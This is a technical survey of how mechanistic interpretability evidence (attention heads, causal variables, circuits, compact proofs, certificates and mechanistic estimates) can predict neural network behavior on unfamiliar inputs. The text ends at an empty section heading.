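To guess a network's rule from familiar strings, the researchers looked at where its heads attend when it gives its answer at the end of the string. They call a position a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation.

A head tracks violations on a string if its attention separates the violations from all the other positions. The researchers looked for heads that did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They called these hierarchical heads, and nearly all were of two types:

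- A violation-detecting head attends to the violations.
- A sign-matching head attends to the violations if the last position is one, and otherwise to the other positions.

The new strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so their last position is never a violation. On `())(`, a violation-detecting head would attend to the third symbol, while a sign-matching head would attend to the other three.

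A network can count parentheses without locating violations, so a head that tracks violations suggests that the network checks nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings, but only 68% of the networks that rejected most new strings had such a head. The absence of a hierarchical head is therefore weaker evidence than its presence, perhaps because a network can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention.

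The researchers also tested predictions on networks they had set aside. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network scores higher than a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

| Evidence used | Networks with familiar training settings | Networks with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
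| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For someone who had already trained similar networks, the training settings would have been a better predictor than the networks' internals. The internal evidence was more useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new. The one-layer networks also inflate the results in the first column, because they never learned nesting and never had a hierarchical head, which made them easy to classify.

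### Heads that work against the rule

An attention pattern can correlate with a rule without helping the network apply it. To test whether the patterns helped, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which erased the patterns but left the rest of the network unchanged. They then grouped the networks by how their heads had behaved on the new strings. Networks with violation-detecting heads now rejected fewer of these strings, as expected if the heads supported the nesting rule. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so those heads had been interfering with the nesting rule even though their presence was a sign of it.

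Ablating one head at a time had similar but weaker effects. Sign-matching heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-symbol rule. The researchers suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning to check nesting, or that they malfunction on new strings.

However, a forecaster would have to classify the heads by their behavior on familiar strings. With that classification, erasing the attention patterns tended to reduce rejections for both types of head, possibly because 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. The study therefore shows that some heads associated with nesting work against it, but it doesn't show that the patterns used for the forecast generally do.

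Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often substantially changed the networks' answers on new strings. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. A researcher who tested this only on familiar strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. The networks may have had backup mechanisms that compensated for the loss on familiar strings but were unreliable on new ones.

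### Seventy-nine models that form questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models trained to turn statements into yes-or-no questions. In every training sentence, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb belonged to the main clause. A model could therefore learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary to the front.

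These rules give different results on the new sentences. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

In 59 of the models, a head in the first three layers gave the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of these 59 models, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary on new sentences, making up 85% of all the models that did so.

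These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. Checking for the head therefore helps predict which rule a model follows, but always guessing the main-clause rule would have been right for about 67% of the models, and using the head raises this only to about 72%. Unlike the parenthesis networks, these models had the same training settings and differed essentially only in their random starting points and data order, so the settings could not have been used to predict which rule a model followed.

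Ablating the heads changed the models' behavior on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. As far as ablation could show, the heads neither supported the rule nor worked against it. The researchers therefore say the reversed effect in the parenthesis networks proves that such cases exist, not that they are general.

### Prediction as the aim of interpretation

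Li and colleagues defend their approach by appealing to instrumentalism, an old view in the philosophy of science that the purpose of a theory is to predict what people will observe. Realists, by contrast, hold that the concepts in a successful theory, such as quarks, refer to things that exist. For an instrumentalist, "this network tracks nesting" is a good description if it leads to correct predictions, even if no one can point to the heads that carry out the rule.

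Geneticists often make predictions from correlations without knowing the full mechanism. Li and colleagues give the example of red hair, which can help predict how people respond to painkillers although it doesn't cause the response. They also warn that interventions can mislead. Editing a cell's genes can activate a tumor-suppressing gene, so experimenters may inadvertently select cells in which that gene is defective. Ablating part of a network might likewise disturb processes that researchers did not mean to study.

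*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compares measurements of the geometry of a model's internal representations to medical biomarkers, which can indicate a patient's future health without a full account of the disease. In image models pretrained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this geometry predicted performance on new data more reliably than accuracy on familiar data did.

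Such a marker has the same weakness as Woodward's barometer, which predicts storms only while nobody interferes with the dial. Hierarchical heads and the nesting rule occurred together in networks trained in a particular way, and another training method might produce one without the other. The lower scores for new training settings are consistent with this, although the easy one-layer cases also explain part of the difference.

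*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that an interpretation that has found a real mechanism should predict behavior on new inputs that preserve the mechanism but break competing shortcuts. The parenthesis strings are roughly this kind of test, because they separate two rules that the training data could not. Yet the sign-matching heads helped predict the right rule even though they interfered with it. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence about which rule a network follows, but weak evidence that a particular component carries it out.

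### Checking whether a known mechanism is running

Huang and colleagues asked whether researchers can tell if a language model's answer to a new prompt is right. They studied Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. The model had to complete IOI sentences, judge whether a price lies between two bounds, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction not to reveal anything about Harry Potter.

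For each task, they started with prompts that the model usually answered correctly, then changed them in two ways that lowered its accuracy. For example, they replaced common American names with Chinese ones in the IOI sentences and added typos to the price questions. They call the changed prompts out of distribution because these prompts differ from the ones used to find the mechanism, though the model may have seen similar text in training.

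Their main method is counterfactual simulation. For IOI, it works like this:

1. Start with a simple causal model of the task. Here it has one intermediate variable, which records whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Find the directions in the residual stream that hold this variable. To do this, a search program takes pairs of familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, swaps part of the activations between them, and adjusts the directions until each swap changes the answer as the causal model predicts.
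3. Run the model on the new prompt. Record its answer and the part of its activations that lies in those directions.
4. Patch that part into runs on several familiar prompts, leaving the rest of their activations alone.
5. Count how often the patched runs give the answer that the variable's new value calls for.

Suppose the model answers a sentence about two Chinese poets with the second name. Patching the recorded activations into familiar sentences should then make it choose the second name there too. If it does so in 19 of 20 runs, the known mechanism probably produced the original answer. If it does so in only 10, the activations don't clearly encode either position, and the answer may have come from somewhere else.

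The score doesn't require anyone to know the right answer to the new prompt. It relies on the assumption that the known mechanism usually produces right answers. The method could therefore miss an error if the model clearly recorded the wrong position and then used it.

### Results on changed prompts

The researchers compared this score with several others, including the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is again chance. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 kinds of changed prompt. The table shows three of these 10 kinds, with the best version of the confidence score.

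| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names in IOI sentences | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Different currency in price questions | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Misleading fifth option in exam questions | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |

Confidence predicted the model's behavior well on familiar prompts, scoring 0.935 on IOI, but less reliably as the prompts changed. In one test, the model saw two cities paired with their country, then had to name the country of a city somewhere else. When the example cities were in Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. When they were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

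In these comparisons, counterfactual simulation differs in both its method and the information it uses. A fairer test of the information alone uses a simple classifier trained to recognize right and wrong answers from activations. The researchers trained it once on the activations that hold the causal variable and once on background activations. Causal features were usually more robust, with the causal version doing better on 7 of the 10 changes and nearly tying on two others. On the last, a rephrased version of IOI, the background version scored 0.749 and the causal one 0.665.

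The method was weakest on MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice exam questions. On unchanged questions it scored 0.785, slightly below confidence at 0.810. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the causal model describes only the step they share, choosing one of the listed options. It doesn't cover how Llama works out the mathematics or the law, so it can't detect an error there. The misleading fifth option, "The correct answer is A", interferes with the choice itself, which may be why counterfactual simulation did better than confidence when that option was added.

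An activation can have a strong causal effect on a model's answer without being a useful predictor of whether the answer is right. Swapping some early-layer activations reliably controlled the answer, but those activations were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model probably computes them correctly whether or not a later step fails.

Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of computation. After the model answers the new prompt, the method runs the model again for each familiar prompt it patches. Because it needs that first run, it can't predict that the model will do badly on Chinese-language prompts before anyone has seen one.

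### Ranking classifiers by their circuits

Banerjee and colleagues predict only which classifier will be more accurate, but they do so before running the classifiers on the new kind of input. Their 48 classifiers covered four architectures, four training methods and three regularization settings (dropout, weight decay or neither).

To obtain circuits, they froze networks already trained on ImageNet and added small trainable layers called adapters. For each object class in each visual style, they set adapter neurons to zero one at a time and kept those with the largest effect on the score for that class. They then measured how these neurons affected one another. In vision transformers, they did the same for attention heads. The circuits leave out most of the original network, and the method doesn't require working out what the remaining parts compute.

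If S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another, and there are c classes, then the score is

(1/c) Σ S_ii − (1/(c(c−1))) Σ S_ij, with i ≠ j in the second sum.

This score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average for different classes. Suppose the dog circuits from photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8 and the horse circuits 0.7, while the two dog–horse comparisons give 0.3 and 0.2. The score is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

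To predict accuracy on cartoons, the method needs labeled images in the training styles (photographs, paintings and sketches) but no cartoons, not even unlabeled ones. Banerjee and colleagues describe this as a prediction from the weights alone, but extracting the circuits requires running the network on those labeled images.

They also need at least two training styles. With only one, the score compares that style with itself, and its rank correlation with accuracy on the new style was between 0.39 and 0.52. With three training styles, the correlation was 0.88 on PACS and 0.82 on Office-Home, which has 65 classes. With five, it was 0.79 on DomainNet, which has 345 classes.

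Scores computed from the weights alone have performed poorly. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) tested several on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, after replacing the weights in some of its layers with random values. Versions with high accuracy and versions with chance-level accuracy could receive the same score.

Accuracy on held-out images from the training styles is a strong baseline for the circuit score to beat. Ranking models by that accuracy gave a correlation of 0.73 on PACS, against 0.88 for the circuit score, so the circuits seem to add information, though less than it would appear from the 0.88 alone. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the result, because circuits extracted from different samples of the same style differed by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.50 for different styles.

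Some of the correlation may come from the training methods. Classifiers trained with a method meant to find patterns shared across styles tended to have high scores and high accuracy, while those trained in the ordinary way tended to be low on both. The researchers report that the score also works within a single architecture. Comparing the score's predictions with predictions from the training method alone, as Li and colleagues did with training settings, would show how much the circuits add.

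*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes a rival approach that uses unlabeled images from the new style. It proposes circuit-based scores for choosing a vision transformer before deployment and monitoring it afterward. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, the monitoring score reached a correlation of 0.98 on PACS, against 0.91 for their own score on vision transformers. The monitoring score did slightly worse than theirs on the two larger benchmarks, and it also needs validation data that cover similar changes in style.

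### What the ranking guarantee covers

Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking becomes more reliable as the number of styles grows. Let m be the average difference between two classifiers' scores over all possible styles, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from style to style. If the researchers sample M styles at random, the probability that they put the two classifiers in the wrong order is at most

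σ² / (M m²).

If m and σ are both 0.1, the bound is 1/3 for three styles and 1/30 for thirty. But "the wrong order" refers to average circuit scores. To turn this into a guarantee about accuracy, the researchers assume that a classifier with higher average accuracy across styles always has a higher average circuit score.

The researchers do not prove this assumption. They argue that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every style must have circuits that stay similar across styles and distinct between classes, but real classifiers are far from perfect. For real classifiers, the evidence for the assumption is the same set of correlations that shows the method works. A correlation of 0.88 also means that the assumption holds only approximately. The researchers report that most exceptions involve classifiers with similar accuracy.

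The proof also assumes that the styles are drawn at random from a population that includes the new one. But a benchmark's designers chose photographs, paintings and sketches deliberately, and hospitals don't pick new scanners at random. Lee and colleagues suggest more generally that stability under changes to the input could help predict behavior out of distribution, though they call detecting generalization failures a significant challenge. Stability across familiar conditions can still end abruptly, as it did when the looped transformers were given longer inputs.

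### Why the studies disagree about causes

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict how it will behave. Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict behavior whether or not it causes that behavior. Much of this conflict arises because the two studies predict different things.

| Study | What it predicts | What it needs first | Must it run the new input? |
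|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Which rule a network will follow | Two candidate rules, and other networks to check the link between pattern and rule | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether an answer is right | A tested causal variable and familiar prompts answered correctly | Yes |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Which classifier will be more accurate | Labeled images from at least two training styles | No |

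Li and colleagues compare different networks, whereas Huang and colleagues compare different inputs to the same network. Even if a sign-matching head is only a side effect of learning to check nesting, we can use its presence to distinguish a network that checks nesting from one that counts. But the head is present for every input, so we can't use its presence to predict which strings the network will get wrong. That requires a signal that varies across inputs with whether the computation succeeds.

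Huang and colleagues found that some signals that change with the input but aren't part of the mechanism work well on familiar prompts, though they usually become less reliable when the prompts change. Li and colleagues tested attention patterns when the networks changed as well as the inputs. Evidence that causal features are more reliable across prompts doesn't show whether they would also be more reliable across training settings.

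The tasks also differ. Li and colleagues knew the two main candidate rules in advance and chose new strings on which those rules always disagree. If a network follows one of them consistently, identifying the rule is enough to predict its answer to every new string. Huang and colleagues had no list of what Llama might do when it fails on a rephrased prompt. It may be doing many different things, so it is most useful to check whether the procedure known to work is still running.

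The two studies also test causes differently. Li and colleagues ablated attention patterns to see whether the network needed them, while Huang and colleagues swapped activations to see whether they controlled the answer. A component with a backup can control the answer even if the network doesn't need it. The heads in the question-forming models might have backups, so the ablations don't prove that those heads have no causal role. Li and colleagues warn that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a mechanism.

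There is still disagreement over how widely the claim about causes applies. Huang and colleagues' results support it for judging a model's answers to individual prompts, provided researchers choose a causal variable that can go wrong when the answer does. The claim is too strong if it covers every kind of prediction, because the sign-matching heads helped identify networks that check nesting even though those heads interfered with the checking. Banerjee and colleagues' circuit score falls between the two positions, because they select neurons by their causal effects but link circuit similarity to accuracy through a correlation across 48 classifiers.

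## What further evidence would justify a prediction?

An error bound would make the account of the two-unit network safe to use on new inputs. The account was "the network outputs x", and for x ≥ 0 its error is 10·max(0, x − 5), the amount unit 2 adds. The error is 0 up to x = 5, reaches 1 at 5.1 and is 20 at 7. No training input was above 4, but someone who can tolerate an error of 1 can use the account from 0 to 5.1 and knows not to use it above that.

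A bound like this, together with a scope condition that specifies which inputs it covers, is the strongest evidence an account can have. On those inputs, the bound limits the total gap between the account and the network, whether the gap comes from a dormant component, a lost detail, a changed role or an untested combination of activations.

Both parts are hard to supply for a large network. The scope condition suggested earlier for the IOI circuit can't be used in a proof until someone writes a rule that decides whether any given string of tokens qualifies. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer can triple the error it receives and add as much as 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers is about 295, even if the real error never exceeds 0.05.

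### Proofs built from an account

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an account of how a trained network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and no perceptron layer. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

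Examining the weights of one network revealed a simple method. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. Given the input 12, 40, 7, 39, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39, and the network outputs 40.

They then wrote proofs that relied on this account to different degrees. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

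| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The split into attention, copying and a direct path from input to output | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole account | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Understanding shortens a proof by reducing the number of cases to check. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of wrong numbers can cause no more error than the worst of them. The cubic proof can therefore cover 12, 40, 7, 39 by checking only sequences that end in 39, have 40 as their largest number and contain at most one of 12 and 7. If the network is right on all of those, it is right on the original sequence. This means the proof goes through combinations of three numbers instead of four.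 It is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible integers.

The sub-cubic proof avoids going through all the triples by bounding parts of the calculation separately and assuming the worst for each. These worst cases may never occur together in any real input. For example, suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 63. Their sum is always 0, but their separate minimums are 0 and −63, so the bound on the sum is −63. Gross and colleagues recover much of this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the minimums. Without that step, the average guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

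These proofs count an input as wrong unless they show that the network gets it right. The missing 30% are therefore inputs for which the proofs could not show this, and the networks fail on very few of them.

A guarantee about average accuracy also may not hold when the distribution of inputs changes. In a typical network, the cubic proof leaves 4.69% of inputs, about 790,000 sequences, unsettled. If a new source of data produced mostly those sequences, the proof would guarantee almost nothing about the network's accuracy on that data. The proof still covers the other 16 million sequences, however often each one appears. For prediction off distribution, the list of inputs that a proof settles is therefore more useful than the percentage.

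More accurate accounts gave tighter guarantees. The sub-cubic proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number. In the trained weights, this pattern was on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one. The ratio varied between networks, and the guarantees tended to be tighter where it was larger, even for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, since they measure both how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

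The main obstacle is the part of the network that the account leaves unexplained. Three matrices combine to produce the attention scores. When Gross and colleagues simplified the combined result, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too loose to be useful. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, proofs for deep networks will stay either long or weak, even if researchers understand the main mechanism well.

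Researchers have carried out such proofs only for very small networks, including the S5 networks described earlier.

### What circuit certificates cover

Two methods from 2026 attach mathematical guarantees to circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that a circuit and its network give nearly the same scores throughout a region of inputs. The region contains every image that differs from one of a few chosen images by at most a small amount. For every image z in it, the certificate guarantees

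‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance that the researchers choose. To prove this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input and use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on what a network can output. The verifier checks whether the difference can ever exceed δ.

A second certificate, for patching, keeps the input fixed and lets the activations outside the circuit take any values the network could produce on inputs in the region. It requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of the network's for all such values. Within the region, this rules out larger errors that a test with too few interventions could miss.

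The researchers compared certified circuits with ordinary ones, which they had checked only on sampled images. They made 100 circuits of each kind for each dataset. All the certified circuits held throughout their regions.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Average time, ordinary | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 2,971 seconds |
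| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet (taxiway images) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 180 seconds |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, for example, they averaged about 19 components, compared with 16 for the ordinary ones. So most of the ordinary circuits had passed a test on samples but failed on some nearly identical image, and adding a few components fixed this.

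How much a certificate shows depends on the size of its region. In the two-unit network, a region that extends 0.5 beyond the training inputs ends at 4.5, and a verifier would approve a circuit containing only unit 1. A region that extends 1.2 beyond them ends at 5.2, where unit 2 adds 2 to the output, so the verifier would reject the same circuit at a tolerance of 1. Hadad and colleagues took their region sizes from a competition for verifiers. Regions of this size include images with faint noise, even noise that an adversary chose, but not drawings or photographs taken from a new angle.

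Several circuits can receive the same certificate. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with six components in which a circuit made of one component and another made of two different components both match the network on every possible input. This ambiguity doesn't undermine predictions inside the certified region, because every certified circuit stays close to the network there. Outside that region, the circuits may diverge from one another, like the alternative subcircuits of the small XOR networks.

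Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify something else, namely that the choice of components doesn't depend on a few examples in the dataset. Their method wraps around any automatic circuit search:

1. Delete each example in the dataset with probability p and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep a component if the search includes it in more than a share τ of the runs, allowing for sampling error. Rule it out if the search excludes it that often, and otherwise leave its status open.

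The decisions to keep or rule out a component then stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p rounded down. For image classifiers the researchers mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. With p = 0.99 the formula gives r = 59, but each run uses only about 1% of the examples, so the dataset has to be large.

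This certificate addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. It does not limit the difference between the circuit's output and the network's on any input, so it rules out none of the four sources of error.

Anani and colleagues also report better experimental results off distribution, but their guarantee doesn't cover them. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs on which the full classifier was right only 7% of the time, their circuits scored 94%, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits. This makes their circuits poor predictors of the classifier, since they are right on most images where it is wrong. The researchers also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. For each test set, they report the best score over all circuit sizes, whereas a forecaster would have to choose the size before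 seeing the new images.

### Estimates that do without proof

Worst-case bounds become useless when many small errors could all add up in the same direction but almost never do, as with random noise in the earlier example of a unit with 10,000 small weights. An estimate of the typical effect may still be accurate in such cases. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing provable bounds with estimates of this kind as a way to handle leftover errors.

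The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research organization, calls such estimates heuristic arguments or, more recently, mechanistic estimates. They are estimates of a network's average behavior, derived from its structure on the assumption that quantities are unrelated unless the structure gives a reason to think otherwise. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophic output requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, which is infeasible, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. The estimate depends heavily on independence. If some part of the network made all three conditions occur together, the true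 probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

The same article describes how such an estimate should treat untested inputs. Suppose an estimator has no information about a network's structure except a rough argument that its average output is 0. The network is run on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural information linking the other inputs to those 100. Its estimate should move toward 1 only if it is given an explanation of why the output is always 1. This is a strict version of the caution that prediction off distribution requires, since it treats results on familiar inputs as no evidence about other inputs unless the mechanism connects them.

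The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, there is an estimator whose estimates of average outputs are at least as accurate as those from random sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator would work from an explanation no larger than roughly the network itself. This explanation can be a formal object that no human could follow, so it might support predictions without giving anyone the kind of understanding that the IOI circuit offers.

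Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for one kind of network, a stack of perceptron layers with random, untrained weights. Their algorithm never runs an input. It works like this:

1. Describe the distribution of inputs by its averages, its covariances (how pairs of values vary together) and, if the budget allows, further numbers that record departures from a bell curve.
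2. Calculate how each layer's weights and activation function change those numbers.
3. At the last layer, read off the average output.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did especially well on rare events. According to the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), sampling N inputs is essentially useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. With a similar amount of computation, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with an error under 30%. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the center's earlier work on rare outputs, also reports that methods with access to a network's internals beat naive sampling.

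An estimator like this could in principle predict behavior off distribution directly, because the researcher specifies the input distribution. The researcher could change the description in step 1 and calculate how often the network would fail on the new inputs before collecting any. But this requires a mathematical description of the new inputs, which is available for board games or simulated physics but very hard to write for ordinary text. The algorithm also assumes that activations stay close to a bell curve. Training can make particular departures from that curve important, so an estimator for trained networks would need a way to identify and track them.

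### Networks with ten weights, and with 432

Even tiny trained networks have turned out to be hard to understand. The center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks. In one family, the network reads a sequence of numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest.

The smallest network in the paper has ten weights. It takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to pick the smaller one. It gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on the region the input lies in. If a₀ and a₁ were equal near the line x₀ = x₁, the sign of the difference would always identify the smaller number. In the trained network they match there to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes errors only in a thin wedge beside the line. The wedge contains about 1 in 13,000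 random inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate.

This account does justify predictions about inputs unlike those in training. The network has no bias terms, so multiplying both numbers by a million multiplies both scores by a million and doesn't change the answer. Apart from rounding errors, the network should be right on any two numbers that differ by more than about one part in 2,000.

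The researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 weights, which reads three numbers, but not one with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of the larger network's 16 neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one. By extending the idea, they built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. An account based on the handmade network would overestimate the trained network's accuracy, as the idealized bracket-matching head did. The researchers would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as sampling does.

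The center's latest results are mixed. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 4, 2026) tests a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimate can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. The paper reports estimators that do so for several mathematical problems, including the share of solutions that satisfy a random logical formula. It also reports a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, that disproves the conjecture in general. The original principle, which requires only that estimates match sampling, is still open.

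Even a successful estimate would be weaker than a bound. It could predict how often a network fails on a specified distribution, but it would not rule out failure on an input that an adversary chose.

### Pushing activations beyond their usual range

Experiments give weaker support than bounds, but researchers can run them on much larger networks. For example, they can set activations to values they never take on familiar inputs. In the two-unit network, setting unit 2 to 1 raises the output by 10, which shows that the account is incomplete. Such tests can expose dormant components and untested combinations, as they did when experimenters set neurons that were outside the XOR subcircuits to unusual values.

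The result doesn't show which inputs would turn unit 2 on. To find out, a researcher has to read the unit's incoming weights or search for an input that activates it. In a deep network, there may also be no input that produces the chosen value, so the test can raise a false alarm. Hadad and colleagues' patching certificate reduces this problem by considering only values that the network can reach in the certified region.

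Each test takes about as much compute as one run of the network, but the number of tests rises quickly when components are tested together. A network with 1,000 components needs 1,000 tests to try one unusual value in each component, and 499,500 to try those values in every pair.

### Training history and repeated runs

A network's training history can indicate what an account of the finished network has missed. Someone who had examined copies saved during training would have known to look for memorized answers in the addition network and for the first-symbol rule in some of the parenthesis networks. Training history helps mainly with dormant components and backups, and using it requires storage for the copies and time to analyze each one.

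The Alignment Research Center wants to make this systematic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a network, use that structure to better estimate how often the network will fail catastrophically, and then train the network to lower the estimate. The center hopes that building the explanation will take no more computation than training, which would roughly double the total computation. The plan depends on estimators that work for large trained networks, and no such estimators exist yet.

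Repeated training runs show how often the same training produces the same mechanism. Gross and colleagues developed their account on one network and then found that the other 150 behaved similarly. If all 151 networks fit an account and the runs are independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of further runs would produce a network that doesn't fit it. The parenthesis networks were much less consistent.

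Finding the same mechanism in several training runs gives a researcher more reason to expect it in a network nobody has inspected. It is less useful for predicting behavior on new inputs, because networks trained on the same data can all fail in the same way. The original CoinRun levels always placed the coin at the far right, so a hundred agents trained on them might all have run past the coin when it was moved.

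### Predictions written down in advance

In many of the studies described so far, researchers knew how a network behaved on new inputs before they explained that behavior. A stronger test is to write down the prediction first. The record would include the account of the mechanism, its scope condition, the new kind of input, the output expected on each input and the result that would count as a failure. Lee and colleagues set a similar standard for claims about how to repair a model. Under their standard, researchers should identify a stable causal unit, predict what interventions on it will do and set clear criteria for success or failure.

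A prediction based on a model's mechanism could be tested on a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. With some popular datasets, models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the sentences. Researchers discovered this through trial and error with specially chosen inputs. If inspecting a model showed that its answer depended only on the second sentence, a researcher could predict that replacing the first sentence would leave the answer unchanged, then check this on pairs where the replacement changes the right answer.

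The choice of new inputs matters as much as the timing. Lee and colleagues cite a feature associated with refusing requests, which researchers had identified from chat-format text. It failed to generalize to web text in the same model. A registered test that used only new chats would probably have missed this failure. Researchers should also compare the prediction with a simple one that ignores the network's internals, such as one based on its training settings.

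If an account correctly predicts the network's output on all of 300 new inputs drawn at random from some source, its error rate on inputs from that source is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million correct predictions with no errors. The test counts errors from all four routes, but only on the kind of input tested, and it offers little protection against an adversary who chooses the inputs.

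Gao and colleagues' forecast about long lists and Taufeeque and colleagues' forecast about the Sokoban planner come closest to this standard, because the researchers had their account before they observed the behavior. Both groups tested a few situations, which they chose because the account implied something surprising about them. This is a good way to test whether a mechanism is real, but it doesn't show how often the account would be right on new inputs in general.

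### Checks while the network runs

A run-time check can test whether an account's scope condition holds for each input. For the two-unit network, the condition could be "unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off". A monitor would then flag x = 7, where unit 2 is on, and x = −3, where unit 1 is off, as inputs to which the account no longer applies. The check takes almost no compute, and it detects when the dormant component becomes active even if no one knew beforehand what that component does.

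A component whose role changes is harder to detect. The unit that computes relu(2x₁ − x₂) copies its input when x₁ and x₂ are equal, but on (2, 1) it outputs 3. If the training inputs ranged from 0 to 4, then 2, 1 and 3 are all within the range seen in training, and a monitor that checks each value separately will not flag them. It would have to check the combination of values, but a large network has too many combinations to list, and some that never appeared in training will be harmless.

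Counterfactual simulation is a more direct check because it tests whether the known mechanism produced the answer, but it requires many extra runs. All such checks come too late for a forecast, but they are useful if someone can act on a warning, for example by sending the input to a person or a different system.

### What is practical for large language models

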